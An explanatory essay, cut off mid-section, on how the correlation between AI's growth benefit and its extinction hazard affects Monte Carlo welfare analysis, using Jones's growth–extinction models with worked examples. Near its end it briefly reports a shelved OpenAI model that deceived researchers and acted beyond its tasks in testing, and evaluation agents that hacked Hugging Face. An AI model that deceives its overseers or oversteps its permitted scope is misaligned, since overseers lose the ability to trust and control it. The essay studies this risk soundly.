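# Correlation between AI's growth benefit and catastrophe hazard in Monte Carlo welfare analysis

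## The growth–extinction model and what a Monte Carlo analysis does with it

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could make people far richer, but it could also kill everyone. Economists study this trade-off with tools they already use for growth and the value of safety. They put a value on faster growth and on survival, then work out how large a chance of extinction a society should accept to get the growth. Both the chance of extinction and the growth AI could bring are very uncertain. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, list expert estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, ranging from 0% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on AI risk). They take 1.75% a year as the historical growth rate and think growth in a fully automated economy could approach 20–30%.

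Monte Carlo analysis is a common way to handle uncertainty this large. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. If AI may bring both great wealth and extinction, whoever sets up the analysis also has to decide, though this is easy to miss, whether the computer should pick the growth rate and the extinction risk independently or whether a high value of one should make a high value of the other more likely.

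The Stanford economist Charles Jones wrote in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version, *The AI Dilemma*, 2024) that the two possibilities "are correlated": the state of the world in which AI could raise living standards enormously is also the one that seems most likely to bring existential risk. He put it more tentatively in a 2024 interview published by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, saying "Maybe those two things go together." In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones adds that tasks machines cannot yet do are "weak links" that hold back growth until nearly all of them are automated, so the big gains come late. The harm may come early, because a bad actor with a powerful AI only has to break one link.

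Jones's calculations don't include the correlation, though. He fixes growth under AI at 10% a year. For the extinction risk he tries 1% and 2% a year, values he describes as "completely made up". Because he uses only one growth rate, the risk can't be correlated with it. The two models themselves show where a correlation would enter and what effect it would have.

### The simple model: how long to run the AI

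In the simple model society makes one choice, the number of years T for which it runs an advanced AI. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at rate g, from c₀ to c₀e^(gT). Running it also carries an annual hazard δ, the yearly rate at which AI causes extinction, so humanity survives the whole run with probability e^(−δT). Jones then takes time out of the problem. All the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and if people survive, they consume the new, higher amount every year for ever. With N people, a discount rate ρ and a utility function u (where being dead counts as zero), expected welfare is

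EU = e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

N and ρ scale everything up or down together, so they have no bearing on the best T. What remains is a comparison at the margin. One more year of AI costs a probability δ of losing u(c). It brings growth worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. Society should stop when the cost has risen to meet the gain, which rearranges to

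v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/δ.

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones gets about 6 for the United States today, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 on typical valuations and a person consumes around $40,000 a year. So the AI is not worth switching on if g/δ is below 6, which at 10% growth means an annual hazard above about 1.7%.

If the AI does clear that bar, how long to carry on depends on how quickly v rises as people get richer. This is governed by γ, the curvature of utility, which economists also call the coefficient of relative risk aversion. Jones uses a standard form:

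u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

The larger γ is, the faster an extra dollar loses its value as consumption rises. When γ is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as c grows, so utility approaches the constant ū but never reaches it. Suppose γ = 2 and today's average American consumption is 1. Matching v = 6 then requires ū = 7, which makes utility today 6. Doubling consumption raises utility to 6.5, multiplying consumption by ten raises it to 6.9, and infinite consumption would give 7. An average American therefore already has six-sevenths of the utility that consumption can provide. Log utility also starts at 6, but it reaches 8.3 at ten times today's consumption and grows without limit.

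The answer depends heavily on γ. With log utility (γ = 1) and an annual hazard of 1%, Jones finds that society should run the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times its starting level, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With the same hazard and γ = 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the annual hazard is 2%, society should never start, even with log utility.

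g and δ enter the stopping rule only as a ratio, which suggests that how their values are paired matters. A small example illustrates this using Jones's formula, though it is not a finding of his. It assumes that growth under AI is either 10% or 20% a year, the annual hazard is either 1% or 2%, and utility is logarithmic.

- If the high values go together and the low values go together, g/δ is 10 in both cases. Society aims for the same 55-fold rise in consumption and accepts the same 33% total risk. The only difference is whether it takes 40 years or 20.
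- If high growth goes with low hazard, g/δ is 20, and society should run the AI for 70 years at a total risk of 50%. The other case is then low growth with high hazard, where g/δ is 5 and the AI should stay off.

Both bullets use the same possible growth rates and hazards and differ only in how they pair them. Under the first pairing, uncertainty about g and δ does not affect how rich society should try to get or how much total risk it should run, but under the second it determines whether society should use the technology at all.

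### The richer model: whether to adopt it at all

Jones's second model drops the choice of T. Society either adopts AI for good or does without it, and the hazard δ is now a one-time probability that everyone dies at the moment of adoption. (He uses the same letter for both. They are different quantities: an annual hazard of 1% over 40 years adds up to a one-time hazard of 33%.)

If the catastrophe does not happen, society gets what can be called survival welfare, U, the discounted sum of the utility of everyone alive from then on. Consumption grows at rate g, people die at rate m, and births arrive at rate b, so the population changes at rate b − m. For γ above 1, Jones solves the sum and gets

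U(g, m) = N₀ū / (ρ − b + m) + [N₀c₀^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)] × 1 / (ρ − b + m + (γ − 1)g).

The first term is what welfare would be if everyone lived at the ceiling ū from the start. The second term is negative and measures how far people fall short of the ceiling as they approach it. Faster growth raises welfare only by shrinking this shortfall. Lower mortality raises the first term by shrinking its denominator, and at γ = 2 or 3 the first term is much larger than the second.

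A planner who maximises expected welfare adopts AI if

(1 − δ) × U(with AI) > U(without AI),

so the highest acceptable hazard is 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI). Jones sets ρ − b at 1%. Without AI, he assumes 2% growth and 1% mortality, and v(c₀) is again 6. The arithmetic for γ = 2 is short enough to do by hand, with N₀ and c₀ both set to 1:

- Without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325.
- With AI and 10% growth: 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.
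- With AI, 10% growth and mortality cut in half to 0.5%: 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458.0. The cutoff is 1 − 325/458.0, or 29%.

The same calculation at γ = 1.01, very close to log utility, gives a cutoff of 35% for 10% growth alone. Jones also calculates cutoffs for a "singularity", by which he means an immediate jump to infinite consumption.

| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity | Singularity, mortality halved |
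|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption moves the cutoff by about two percentage points, while halving mortality moves it by 24. Jones's explanation is that deaths avoided are "in the same units" as deaths from extinction, whereas consumption passes through a bounded utility function. So the growth benefit (the welfare gain from AI if humanity survives) has two parts, higher consumption and lower mortality, which differ greatly in size, at least when γ is above 1. An analyst who asks whether the benefit is correlated with the hazard needs to know which part is meant.

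Some of the mortality effect comes from adding up utility across people. The model holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and a planner who maximizes total utility counts that as a gain. Jones checks this with a simpler model in which the same number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling lifespans in that model doubles the population alive at any time, and the planner accepts up to a 50% chance of extinction to get it. The effect therefore doesn't require endless population growth, but it still depends on adding up lives.

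There are other reasons to treat the cutoffs as rough. Jones points out that his planner treats 10% of people dying and a 10% chance that everybody dies as equally bad, while many people feel the second is worse, which would lower the cutoffs. Growiec and Prettner also prefer γ above 1, because most estimates of individual risk aversion lie there, but they warn that nobody knows whether a number that describes how people smooth their own consumption also describes how much extinction risk humanity should take. The published numbers also differ a little. In his conference slides *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) summarised the earlier cutoffs as "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3, which fits the 1.9% at γ = 3 but not the 4.9% that the 2023 formula yields at γ = 2.

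### What a Monte Carlo analysis adds

The cutoff approach lets Jones avoid choosing a value for δ. He calculates how much risk would be acceptable at a given growth rate, and readers can compare that with their own estimate of the risk. This works well for someone who has one growth rate and one hazard in mind, but it provides no way to handle uncertainty about both, such as thinking that growth under AI might be 3%, 10% or 25%, and the hazard anything from a fraction of a percent to a half.

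A Monte Carlo analysis takes that spread of beliefs as its input. The analyst writes down a distribution for each uncertain quantity, which gives its possible values and how likely each one is. The computer then draws one complete set of values (one g, one δ, perhaps one m and one γ) and calculates (1 − δ)U(g, m) for it. After many draws, the analyst averages the results and compares the average with welfare without AI. In 2025, Jones ran 10 million simulations of this general kind to study a related question, how much to spend on making AI safer.

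The distribution of one quantity taken alone is its marginal distribution. The joint distribution describes all the quantities together, including how they move with one another. The marginals do not determine the joint distribution, and a table with two values of each quantity is enough to show why. Suppose that growth under AI is equally likely to be 3% or 10%, and that the one-time hazard is equally likely to be 3% or 10%. (These values are for illustration only.) One joint distribution that fits is:

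| | Hazard 3% | Hazard 10% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth 3% | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Growth 10% | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The totals along the edges are the marginal distributions, and the four cells inside are the joint distribution. In this table high growth tends to come with high hazard, which is positive dependence. Swapping the 40s and the 10s gives negative dependence, where high growth tends to come with low hazard. Putting 25% in every cell gives independence, where the chance of each pair is the product of the two separate chances and knowing the growth rate does not help the analyst predict the hazard. In perfect dependence, positive or negative, two cells hold 50% each and the other two are empty, so one quantity determines the other. The totals are the same in all of these cases, so an analyst cannot determine which table to use by choosing the ranges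 for growth and hazard more carefully.

Assuming independence, with 25% in every cell, is as definite a claim about the world as assuming 40% and 10%. Analysts often make this assumption without thinking, because the easiest code to write draws each quantity from its own distribution and pairs the results. For AI, independence implies that someone who learned that AI was about to multiply economic growth fivefold should not change their estimate of the danger in either direction, which Jones seems to disagree with.

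At γ = 2, Jones's formula gives a hazard cutoff of 4.9% when growth is 10% and 1.5% when growth is 3%. Only one cell of the table therefore favours adopting AI, the one with 10% growth and a 3% hazard. That cell holds 10% of the draws under the positive dependence shown above, 25% under independence and 40% under negative dependence. Changing only the dependence, with both marginal distributions fixed, could therefore quadruple the reported "share of simulations in which AI is worth the risk".

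A planner who has to decide before learning which cell is the true one, however, should compare average welfare with AI against average welfare without it. In this example, average welfare is higher without AI under every one of these patterns. The dependence shifts the average by the covariance between δ and U, but the shift is far too small to change the choice. Dependence can therefore greatly change one summary of a Monte Carlo analysis while barely affecting another summary of the same draws.

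### Outcomes exclude each other, but parameters can still be correlated

There is a quick argument that a Monte Carlo analysis should pair high growth with low hazard. Extinction ends consumption, so any world that has decades of 10% growth is one in which the catastrophe did not happen. On this argument, growth and extinction have to be negatively correlated.

The premise is right, but the conclusion does not follow from it. The argument is about what happens in a given world, whereas a Monte Carlo analysis draws parameters, namely the hazard δ, which is the probability that everyone dies, and the growth rate that people would get if they survived. The rule (1 − δ)U already accounts for the fact that extinction and growth cannot both happen, because it counts welfare as zero if everyone dies and as U if they survive.

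Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there are 200 possible worlds. In 100 of them AI is fairly weak, with a hazard of 3% and 3% growth for the survivors. In the other 100 it is powerful, with a hazard of 10% and 10% growth for the survivors. On average, 3 of the weak-AI worlds end and 97 grow at 3%, while 10 of the powerful-AI worlds end and 90 grow at 10%. No world gets both extinction and growth, so the outcomes exclude each other perfectly. Yet the parameters have perfect positive dependence, since anyone who knows the growth rate for survivors also knows the hazard. Suppose an analyst saw that the outcomes exclude each other and therefore paired high growth with low hazard in the draws. The analysis would already penalise extinction correctly through (1 − δ), and the draws would represent worlds that nobody had reason to believe in.

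Jones's remark that the possibilities are correlated makes sense only as a claim about parameters. He says that the worlds in which AI *could* bring enormous gains also seem the most likely to carry existential risk.

The two outcomes exclude each other this cleanly only because Jones puts all of the risk at the moment of adoption. Growiec and Prettner let it arrive later, for instance when the side effects of growth build up or when an AI that started out with good goals drifts away from them. A society could then have thirty years of rapid growth before dying out. They therefore multiply each year's utility by the probability of surviving to that year, instead of multiplying the whole welfare sum by a single factor of 1 − δ. The distinction between outcomes and parameters still holds, because the analyst draws a growth rate that applies while people are alive and a separate schedule of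 risk.

The growth figure therefore has to mean growth given survival, as it does in Jones's thought experiment, where growth is 10% a year "if nothing goes wrong". Forecasts from other sources may not meet this condition. Suppose that growth given survival would be 10% whatever the hazard, and that forecasters asked for "expected growth" count extinction as zero growth. A forecaster who puts the hazard at 10% will then answer 9%, and one who puts it at 50% will answer 5%. Feeding the 9% into U and multiplying by 0.9 counts the risk of extinction twice. This has a modest effect on the cutoff, which by Jones's formula falls from 35% to 32% at γ = 1.01 and from 4.9% to 4.7% at γ = 2. It distorts the correlation much more. Across forecasters, growth figures now fall as hazards rise, with a rank correlation of −1, even though growth given survival is unrelated to the hazard in this example. To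 avoid this, an analyst has to ask two separate questions: how likely is the catastrophe, and how fast would consumption grow if it did not happen?

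## How dependence between growth and hazard changes expected welfare

The expected welfare of adopting AI is the average of (1 − δ)U over all the draws. Write E for an average over draws. Multiplying out gives

E[(1 − δ)U] = E[U] − E[δU],

and only the last term depends on how the draws pair hazards with survival welfare. The covariance isolates that part. It is Cov(δ, U) = E[δU] − E[δ] × E[U], which is positive when δ and U tend to lie above their averages together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Substituting,

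E[(1 − δ)U] = (1 − E[δ]) × E[U] − Cov(δ, U).

The first term uses only the separate averages of δ and U, and it is what an analyst gets by drawing the two independently. Dependence affects expected welfare only through the covariance. Positive dependence lowers the expected welfare of adopting AI, because the catastrophe then tends to strike worlds where AI would have done the most good. If the dependence is negative, expected welfare rises because the catastrophe tends to strike worlds where AI would have done little good.

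Expected welfare can also be written using an adjusted hazard, δ*, as (1 − δ*) × E[U]. Here δ* = E[δU]/E[U] is the average hazard after weighting each draw by the welfare at stake in it. Positive dependence makes δ* higher than the unweighted average hazard.

### Two cases at γ = 2

Two simple examples show how much the size of the effect can vary. They use Jones's formula at γ = 2, where welfare without AI is 325, but they are not his findings. Each value below has a 50% probability.

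- Case A: AI either leaves growth at 2% or raises it to 10%, so U is 325 or 341.7. The hazard is either zero or 5%.
- Case B: AI either changes nothing or raises growth to 10% and also halves mortality, so U is 325 or 458.0. The hazard is either zero or 30%.

| | Without AI | With AI, perfect negative dependence | With AI, independent | With AI, perfect positive dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
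| Case A | 325.0 | 325.2 | 325.0 | 324.8 |
| Case B | 325.0 | 342.7 | 332.8 | 322.8 |

In Case B, the average U is 391.5 and the average hazard is 15%, so expected welfare under independence is 0.85 × 391.5 = 332.8 and the planner adopts AI. Perfect positive dependence leaves both averages unchanged, but half the draws have U = 325 and no hazard, while the other half have U = 458.0 and a 30% hazard, which makes them worth 0.7 × 458.0 = 320.6. Expected welfare falls to 322.8, and the planner does better without AI.

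The ten-point difference comes from how hazards are paired with welfare values. Suppose we have two draws from Case B, one with the high U and one with the low U, and only one carries the 30% hazard. If the hazard falls on the draw worth 458.0, it lowers expected welfare on that draw by 137.4. If the analyst swaps the two hazards without changing any values, the 30% hazard falls on the draw worth 325 and the reduction is 97.5. The swap raises the combined expected welfare of the two draws by 39.9, which is the gap in hazard times the gap in welfare, 0.30 × 133.0.

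Swapping also gives a way to find the lowest and highest possible expected welfare. An analyst with a million draws of U and a million of δ can sort both lists in ascending order, pair them off and average welfare across the pairs. This gives the lowest expected welfare of any pairing of those draws. Sorting one list in descending order instead gives the highest.

### The break-even correlation

Case B changes from "adopt" to "don't adopt" when the linear correlation between U and δ reaches about 0.78. Under independence, adopting AI beats doing without it by 7.76, so the two options break even when the covariance equals 7.76. The linear correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. When a quantity has two equally likely values, its standard deviation is half the gap between them, which is 66.5 for U and 0.15 for δ. Their product is 9.97, so the break-even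 correlation is 7.76/9.97.

That is a strong link, with hazard and U both high or both low in 89% of draws. The table in the previous section, with 40% in each matching cell, has a correlation of only 0.6. At that correlation, the planner in Case B would still adopt AI, with an expected welfare of 326.8.

The general formula, writing U₀ for welfare without AI and σ for a standard deviation, is

break-even correlation = [(1 − E[δ]) × E[U] − U₀] / (σ_δ × σ_U).

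If the break-even correlation is above 1 or below −1, no dependence can change the decision. In *The Effect of Neglecting Correlations When Propagating Uncertainty*, Smith, Ryan and Evans (1992) used error-propagation formulas for normal and lognormal inputs to look for rules of thumb for when risk analysts can safely ignore correlations. For a yes-or-no decision about AI, the break-even formula shows when this is safe, and it needs only the two marginal distributions.

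Even when the break-even correlation is between −1 and 1, dependence may not be able to reverse the decision, because lopsided distributions may not be able to reach that correlation. Suppose the U values are those of Case B, but the hazard is 10% with probability 90% and 60% with probability 10%. The hazard's average and standard deviation are the same as in Case B, so the break-even correlation is still 0.78. But the correlation can't exceed 0.33, because even if every draw with the 60% hazard has the high U, most draws with the high U have the 10% hazard. Sorting the draws avoids this problem by finding the attainable limits directly.

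### Why the effect is tiny in one case and decisive in the other

The covariance cannot exceed σ_δ × σ_U. This cap is 8.3 × 0.025 = 0.21 in Case A and 9.97 in Case B. It is 48 times as large in Case B because the spread of U is eight times as large and the spread of δ is six times as large.

At γ = 2, consumption growth alone can't make the cap large. Even infinite consumption would raise U only from 325 to 350, so if AI does not reduce growth, the standard deviation of U is at most 12.5. With hazards anywhere between zero and 10%, dependence can then change expected welfare by at most 0.63, or 0.2%. This is why the choice never changed in the previous section's example with growth and hazard of 3% or 10%, where the cap is 0.2 and expected welfare is 11 higher without AI.

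Separating the two benefits shows that mortality makes the difference in Case B. Suppose that growth is 2% or 10% and mortality is 1% or 0.5%, with all four combinations equally likely, and that the hazard is again zero or 30%. If the hazard is independent of both, adopting AI is worth 332.1. If the hazard is high exactly when growth is high, the figure is 330.7 and the planner still adopts. If it is high exactly when mortality is low, the figure is 323.5 and the planner does not adopt. At this curvature, a link between hazard and growth matters little, but a link between hazard and lower mortality could change the decision. Jones's remark about correlation concerns living standards, and so addresses the less important of the two links.

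That changes when utility is logarithmic or close to it. Under Jones's formula with γ = 1.01, welfare is 349.5 without AI and 538.1 with 10% growth. These figures are comparable across the two curvatures because an extra unit of consumption today adds one unit of utility in both. Consumption growth alone now raises welfare by 189, more than growth and halved mortality together do in Case B. If U is equally likely to take either value and the hazard is equally likely to be zero or 40%, adopting is worth 355.0 under independence and 336.2 under perfect positive dependence. The break-even correlation is 0.29.

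The gap also widens as growth rises. Raising growth from 10% to 30% adds 5 to U at γ = 2 and 414 at γ = 1.01. With exactly logarithmic utility, U has no upper bound, so there is no limit to how much dependence can change expected welfare. The correlation therefore matters to an analyst who thinks explosive growth is possible and prefers near-logarithmic utility, even without any gain in lifespan.

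But a large cap can change a decision only if the choice is also close. The next table keeps each pair of U values, sets the lower hazard at zero, and shows the range of the higher hazard over which some form of dependence would change the decision.

| Setting | Values of U | Dependence can matter if the higher hazard is |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 2, growth only (as in Case A) | 325 or 341.7 | 4.9% to 5.1% |
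| γ = 2, growth and mortality (as in Case B) | 325 or 458.0 | 29% to 41% |
| γ = 1.01, growth only | 349.5 or 538.1 | 35% to 54% |

Below each range, the planner adopts AI regardless of the dependence, and above it the planner never does. The lower ends are Jones's own cutoffs for these settings because, under perfect positive dependence, the choice depends only on whether the hazard is acceptable in the worlds where AI raises growth. In the other worlds AI does nothing and carries no hazard, so they are worth the same as having no AI.

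Case A was built to fall inside the very narrow range where dependence can change the decision. Under independence the two options tie, so the break-even correlation is zero and any positive dependence, however small, makes AI the worse choice. A planner who gets the dependence wrong in this case loses at most 0.2 out of 325 in expected welfare. In terms of the welfare-weighted hazard δ*, that maximum loss equals an extra 0.06 percentage points of extinction risk, or about five million expected deaths in a population of eight billion.

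### The rule for other functions

A Monte Carlo analysis usually reports more than expected welfare, and dependence can raise some of these results and lower others. The direction depends on the cross-effect of the function being averaged. A function f(x, y) has a positive cross-effect if raising x adds more to f when y is high than when y is low, and a negative one if it adds less. For smooth functions, the cross-effect has the same sign as the mixed second derivative. For (1 − δ)U that derivative is −1, so an extra unit of survival welfare adds less to expected welfare when people are less likely to survive.

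With the marginal distributions fixed, more positive dependence lowers the average of any function f whose cross-effect is negative everywhere and raises it if the cross-effect is positive everywhere. Tchen (1980) proved a version of this rule in probability theory, in *Inequalities for Distributions with Given Marginals*. Epstein and Tanny (1980) developed a version in economics, in *Increasing Generalized Correlation*, starting from the swap. The swap takes a small amount of probability from each of the two mixed outcomes (one quantity high, the other low) and adds the same amount to each of the two matched outcomes (both high or both low). This keeps the marginal distributions the same and changes the average of f by that amount of probability times the cross-effect.

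Epstein and Tanny call one joint distribution more positively dependent than another if, for every pair of thresholds, it gives at least as high a chance that both quantities fall below their thresholds. They prove that, for quantities with finitely many values, a finite series of swaps turns the less dependent distribution into the more dependent one. Every swap moves the average of f in the same direction, so the whole series does too.

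The sign of the cross-effect is easy to get backwards. *A Good Sign for Multivariate Risk Taking* (Eeckhoudt, Rey and Schlesinger, 2006) explains cross-effects with 50–50 gambles over wealth and health. Someone who prefers an even chance of losing one or the other to an even chance of losing both or neither is "correlation averse" and has a negative cross-effect. But someone who thinks money is worth little without the health to enjoy it has the opposite preference. The planner in Jones's model also has that preference, and would choose an even gamble between "rich and safe" and "poor and in danger" over one between "rich but in danger" and "poor but safe". The cross-effect is therefore positive between U and the probability of *survival*, and negative between U and the *hazard*.

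Spending on AI safety is an example with the opposite sign. In the 2025 simulations, Jones draws each parameter from its own uniform distribution. The hazard ranges from 0 to 2%, and the value of a remaining life ranges from 90 to 270 years of consumption, with the upper end allowing for AI benefits such as longer lives. Willingness to pay for safety depends on the product of the two, which has a positive cross-effect. An illustrative calculation from those ranges puts the average product at 1.8 years of consumption under independence and 2.1 under perfect positive dependence, a sixth more. Jones's approximate rule for optimal spending also subtracts a term for how ineffective the spending is, and spending cannot fall below zero. This floor does not change the direction of the effect, because *Stochastic Orderings of Multivariate Elliptical Distributions* (2019) includes a lemma that an increasing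 function with a positive cross-effect keeps that cross-effect when a floor is added. The belief that the most beneficial AI is also the most dangerous therefore weakens the case for adopting AI but strengthens the case for spending on its safety.

The rule does not determine whether positive dependence raises or lowers the share of draws in which AI is worth the risk. In the previous section's example, only the cell with high growth and low hazard favoured AI, and positive dependence cut the share from 25% to 10%. If the two hazards are instead 1% and 3%, with growth still at 3% or 10% and γ = 2, three of the four cells favour AI. Positive dependence makes the exception, low growth with the higher hazard, rarer, so the share rises from 75% to 90%. An analyst who reports only this share could conclude that a positive correlation makes AI look better, even though it lowers expected welfare.

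For some functions, dependence has no effect on the expected value. Epstein and Tanny show that these are exactly the functions that can be written as a function of x plus a function of y. The logarithm of (1 − δ)U is one, because it equals log(1 − δ) + log U. A cautious planner who averaged the logarithm of welfare across draws, to give bad draws more weight, would get a certainty equivalent of 322.8 in Case B however the draws were paired. This is below 325, so the planner would turn down AI whatever the correlation.

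### Which correlation belongs in the formula

The formula uses the covariance between the hazard δ and survival welfare U, but people usually have opinions about how the hazard relates to growth g. Because U rises with growth, the rule still gives the right direction whenever growth and hazard are more positively dependent at every pair of thresholds. A single correlation coefficient is weaker evidence, because Epstein and Tanny prove that comparing covariances is enough only for functions of the form a(x) + b(y) + αxy. The function (1 − δ)U has that form in δ and U, but generally not in δ and g, because U is a curved function of g.

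Growth and hazard can be positively correlated even when survival welfare and hazard are negatively correlated. Suppose growth is equally likely to be 2%, 10% or 30%, with corresponding hazards of 8%, 0% and 8%. The linear correlation between growth and hazard is +0.24, and their rank correlation, which uses only the ordering, is zero. Yet at γ = 2 the linear correlation between survival welfare and hazard is −0.29, so the dependence slightly raises expected welfare. This happens because most of the welfare gain comes from raising growth from 2% to 10%, and hazard falls over that range. With logarithmic utility, survival welfare is a linear function of growth, so the two linear correlations are equal.

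Meyer and Strulovici (2011), in *Increasing Interdependence of Multivariate Distributions*, criticise linear correlation for a related reason. They construct two joint distributions over low, medium and high values. Which one has the higher linear correlation depends on whether the medium value is above or below the midpoint of the other two. A rank correlation doesn't have this defect. Tchen shows that it always rises when dependence becomes more positive in the strict sense, as linear correlation does. But a higher value of either coefficient doesn't prove that dependence is stronger at every pair of thresholds, except within some families of distributions, such as the bivariate normal.

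Most analyses draw more than two uncertain quantities, and Meyer and Strulovici show that the theory gets harder at three. Definitions of "more dependent" that agree for two quantities differ for three or more, and perfect negative dependence no longer has an obvious meaning. Most of this doesn't affect the adoption decision, because an analyst can calculate U for each draw from growth, mortality and whatever else varies, and then needs only the covariance of U with δ. But the analyst can't treat E[U] as fixed while changing how growth and mortality move together. With the values of Case B, E[U] is 391.5 if fast growth always comes with longer lives and 389.9 if it never does, because faster growth is worth more to people who live longer.

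## Reasons to expect growth and hazard to rise together or to move apart

An analyst choosing a sign for the dependence needs a view on what makes some AI futures richer than others, and whether the same thing makes them more dangerous. Survey answers can help estimate the strength of the dependence, but not identify its cause. Several mechanisms would make the dependence positive and several would make it negative, and a few that look negative are positive under some conditions.

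### Capability and speed as common causes

Growth and hazard both depend on how capable AI becomes. If progress stalls well short of human ability, AI will make some work cheaper without automating the economy, so growth will rise only a little, and AI will be unlikely to be able to take over the world. If AI surpasses people at nearly everything, the last of Jones's weak links disappears and growth can take off, but people may then be unable to stop an AI that works against them. In a Monte Carlo analysis that treats capability as uncertain, higher draws of capability would raise both g and δ.

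Jones points out that a bad actor needs to break only one link, so hazard could climb at a moderate level of capability, well before growth does. That weakens the linear correlation between them. But their covariance can't be negative if capability is the only thing that varies and neither growth nor hazard ever falls as capability rises.

Safety assessments of current models offer some evidence for the hazard half of this mechanism. In its *Risk Report* (2026), the AI company Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess in October 2026 was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the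 models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If limited capability keeps the hazard low, the hazard should rise as capability does, unless safeguards and alignment improve enough to make up for it.

This is a fairly quick expert judgment about one company's models. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it redacted nothing. A judgment about one group of models also cannot show how steeply hazard rises with capability.

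The trend over 2026 also fits the mechanism. Anthropic had rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in its previous report, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger from AI that automates AI research, this time with access to extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. An analyst who models hazard as a function of capability may want to include a sudden jump, since Anthropic lists sudden changes with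 scale among the limitations of its own assessment.

Speed could add to the hazard separately from capability. Fast development leaves less time to test each system and learn from its failures before the next one arrives. Competition makes this worse. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Benton also warns that AI able to improve itself could turn progress from "merely fast to uncontrollable". Such a race would bring growth forward and raise the hazard at the same time.

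But the fast route can have a higher annual hazard without being more dangerous overall, because it takes fewer years. If AI develops twice as fast, the annual hazard must more than double for total risk to rise.

### Why safer AI could also bring more growth

Developers may hold back a system they consider unsafe, so its benefits arrive late or never. For example, OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. The company expected the model to carry out more complex tasks with less human help (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). In testing, the model tried to deceive researchers and to act beyond the scope of its tasks (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release a model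 that "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

The delay was short. By November 17, the testing firm Artificial Analysis was ranking a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, second among all models. A gap of some weeks has no visible effect on decades of growth, so the case shows that the mechanism exists but not that it is large. Safety problems would have to keep systems off the market for years to matter in a growth model.

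Even then, holding back unsafe systems doesn't always produce negative dependence, because it lowers the hazard as well as growth. Suppose, for illustration, that AI turns out either easy or hard to control. If it is easy, companies release it, growth is 10% and the hazard is 1%. If it is hard, they hold most of it back and growth is 4%. Without that caution, the hazard would have been 20%.

- If caution removes half of the danger, the hazard is 10%. Low growth then goes with high hazard, and the dependence is negative.
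- If caution removes 99% of the danger, the hazard is 0.2%. Low growth then goes with low hazard, and the dependence is positive.

The correlation changes sign when caution removes 95% of the danger. The argument for a negative correlation therefore holds only if caution reduces growth and is fairly ineffective at preventing catastrophe.

Caution about releases may be fairly ineffective. A company can use a model internally without selling it, and Anthropic's report describes catastrophic harm through external use as unlikely compared with harm through internal use, at least for the kinds of misalignment it considers there. Benton mentions hundreds of OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, so the attack did not depend on a public release. And if one company holds back a model, a less careful rival may still release its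 own.

GPT-6.1 Astra is also evidence that growth and hazard rise together. Its selling point was that it could work with less human help, and the same independence gives an AI more room to do things nobody asked for. Among the models that companies release, the most useful ones may well be the most dangerous.

Reliability is another reason safety and growth might go together. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) uses the example of Waymo's taxis, which by June 2026 had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Waymo started in a few Phoenix suburbs with easy roads and good weather. Because the cars were reliable there, the company could put them on the road, which gave it the data to make them more capable. If AI in general develops this way, the worlds with the safest systems will also be the ones where businesses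 use AI most.

Skorburg doesn't think current AI agents are developing this way, since their reliability lags far behind their capability. Skorburg argues that this gap protects people from an AI takeover for now. An agent that keeps making mistakes in long tasks is less useful to a business and less able to carry out a long plan against human wishes. Greater reliability in completing tasks could therefore raise both growth and hazard. Only reliability in doing what people want clearly supports negative dependence, so an analyst should not use one kind of reliability as a proxy for the other.

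### Faster growth as a way out of danger

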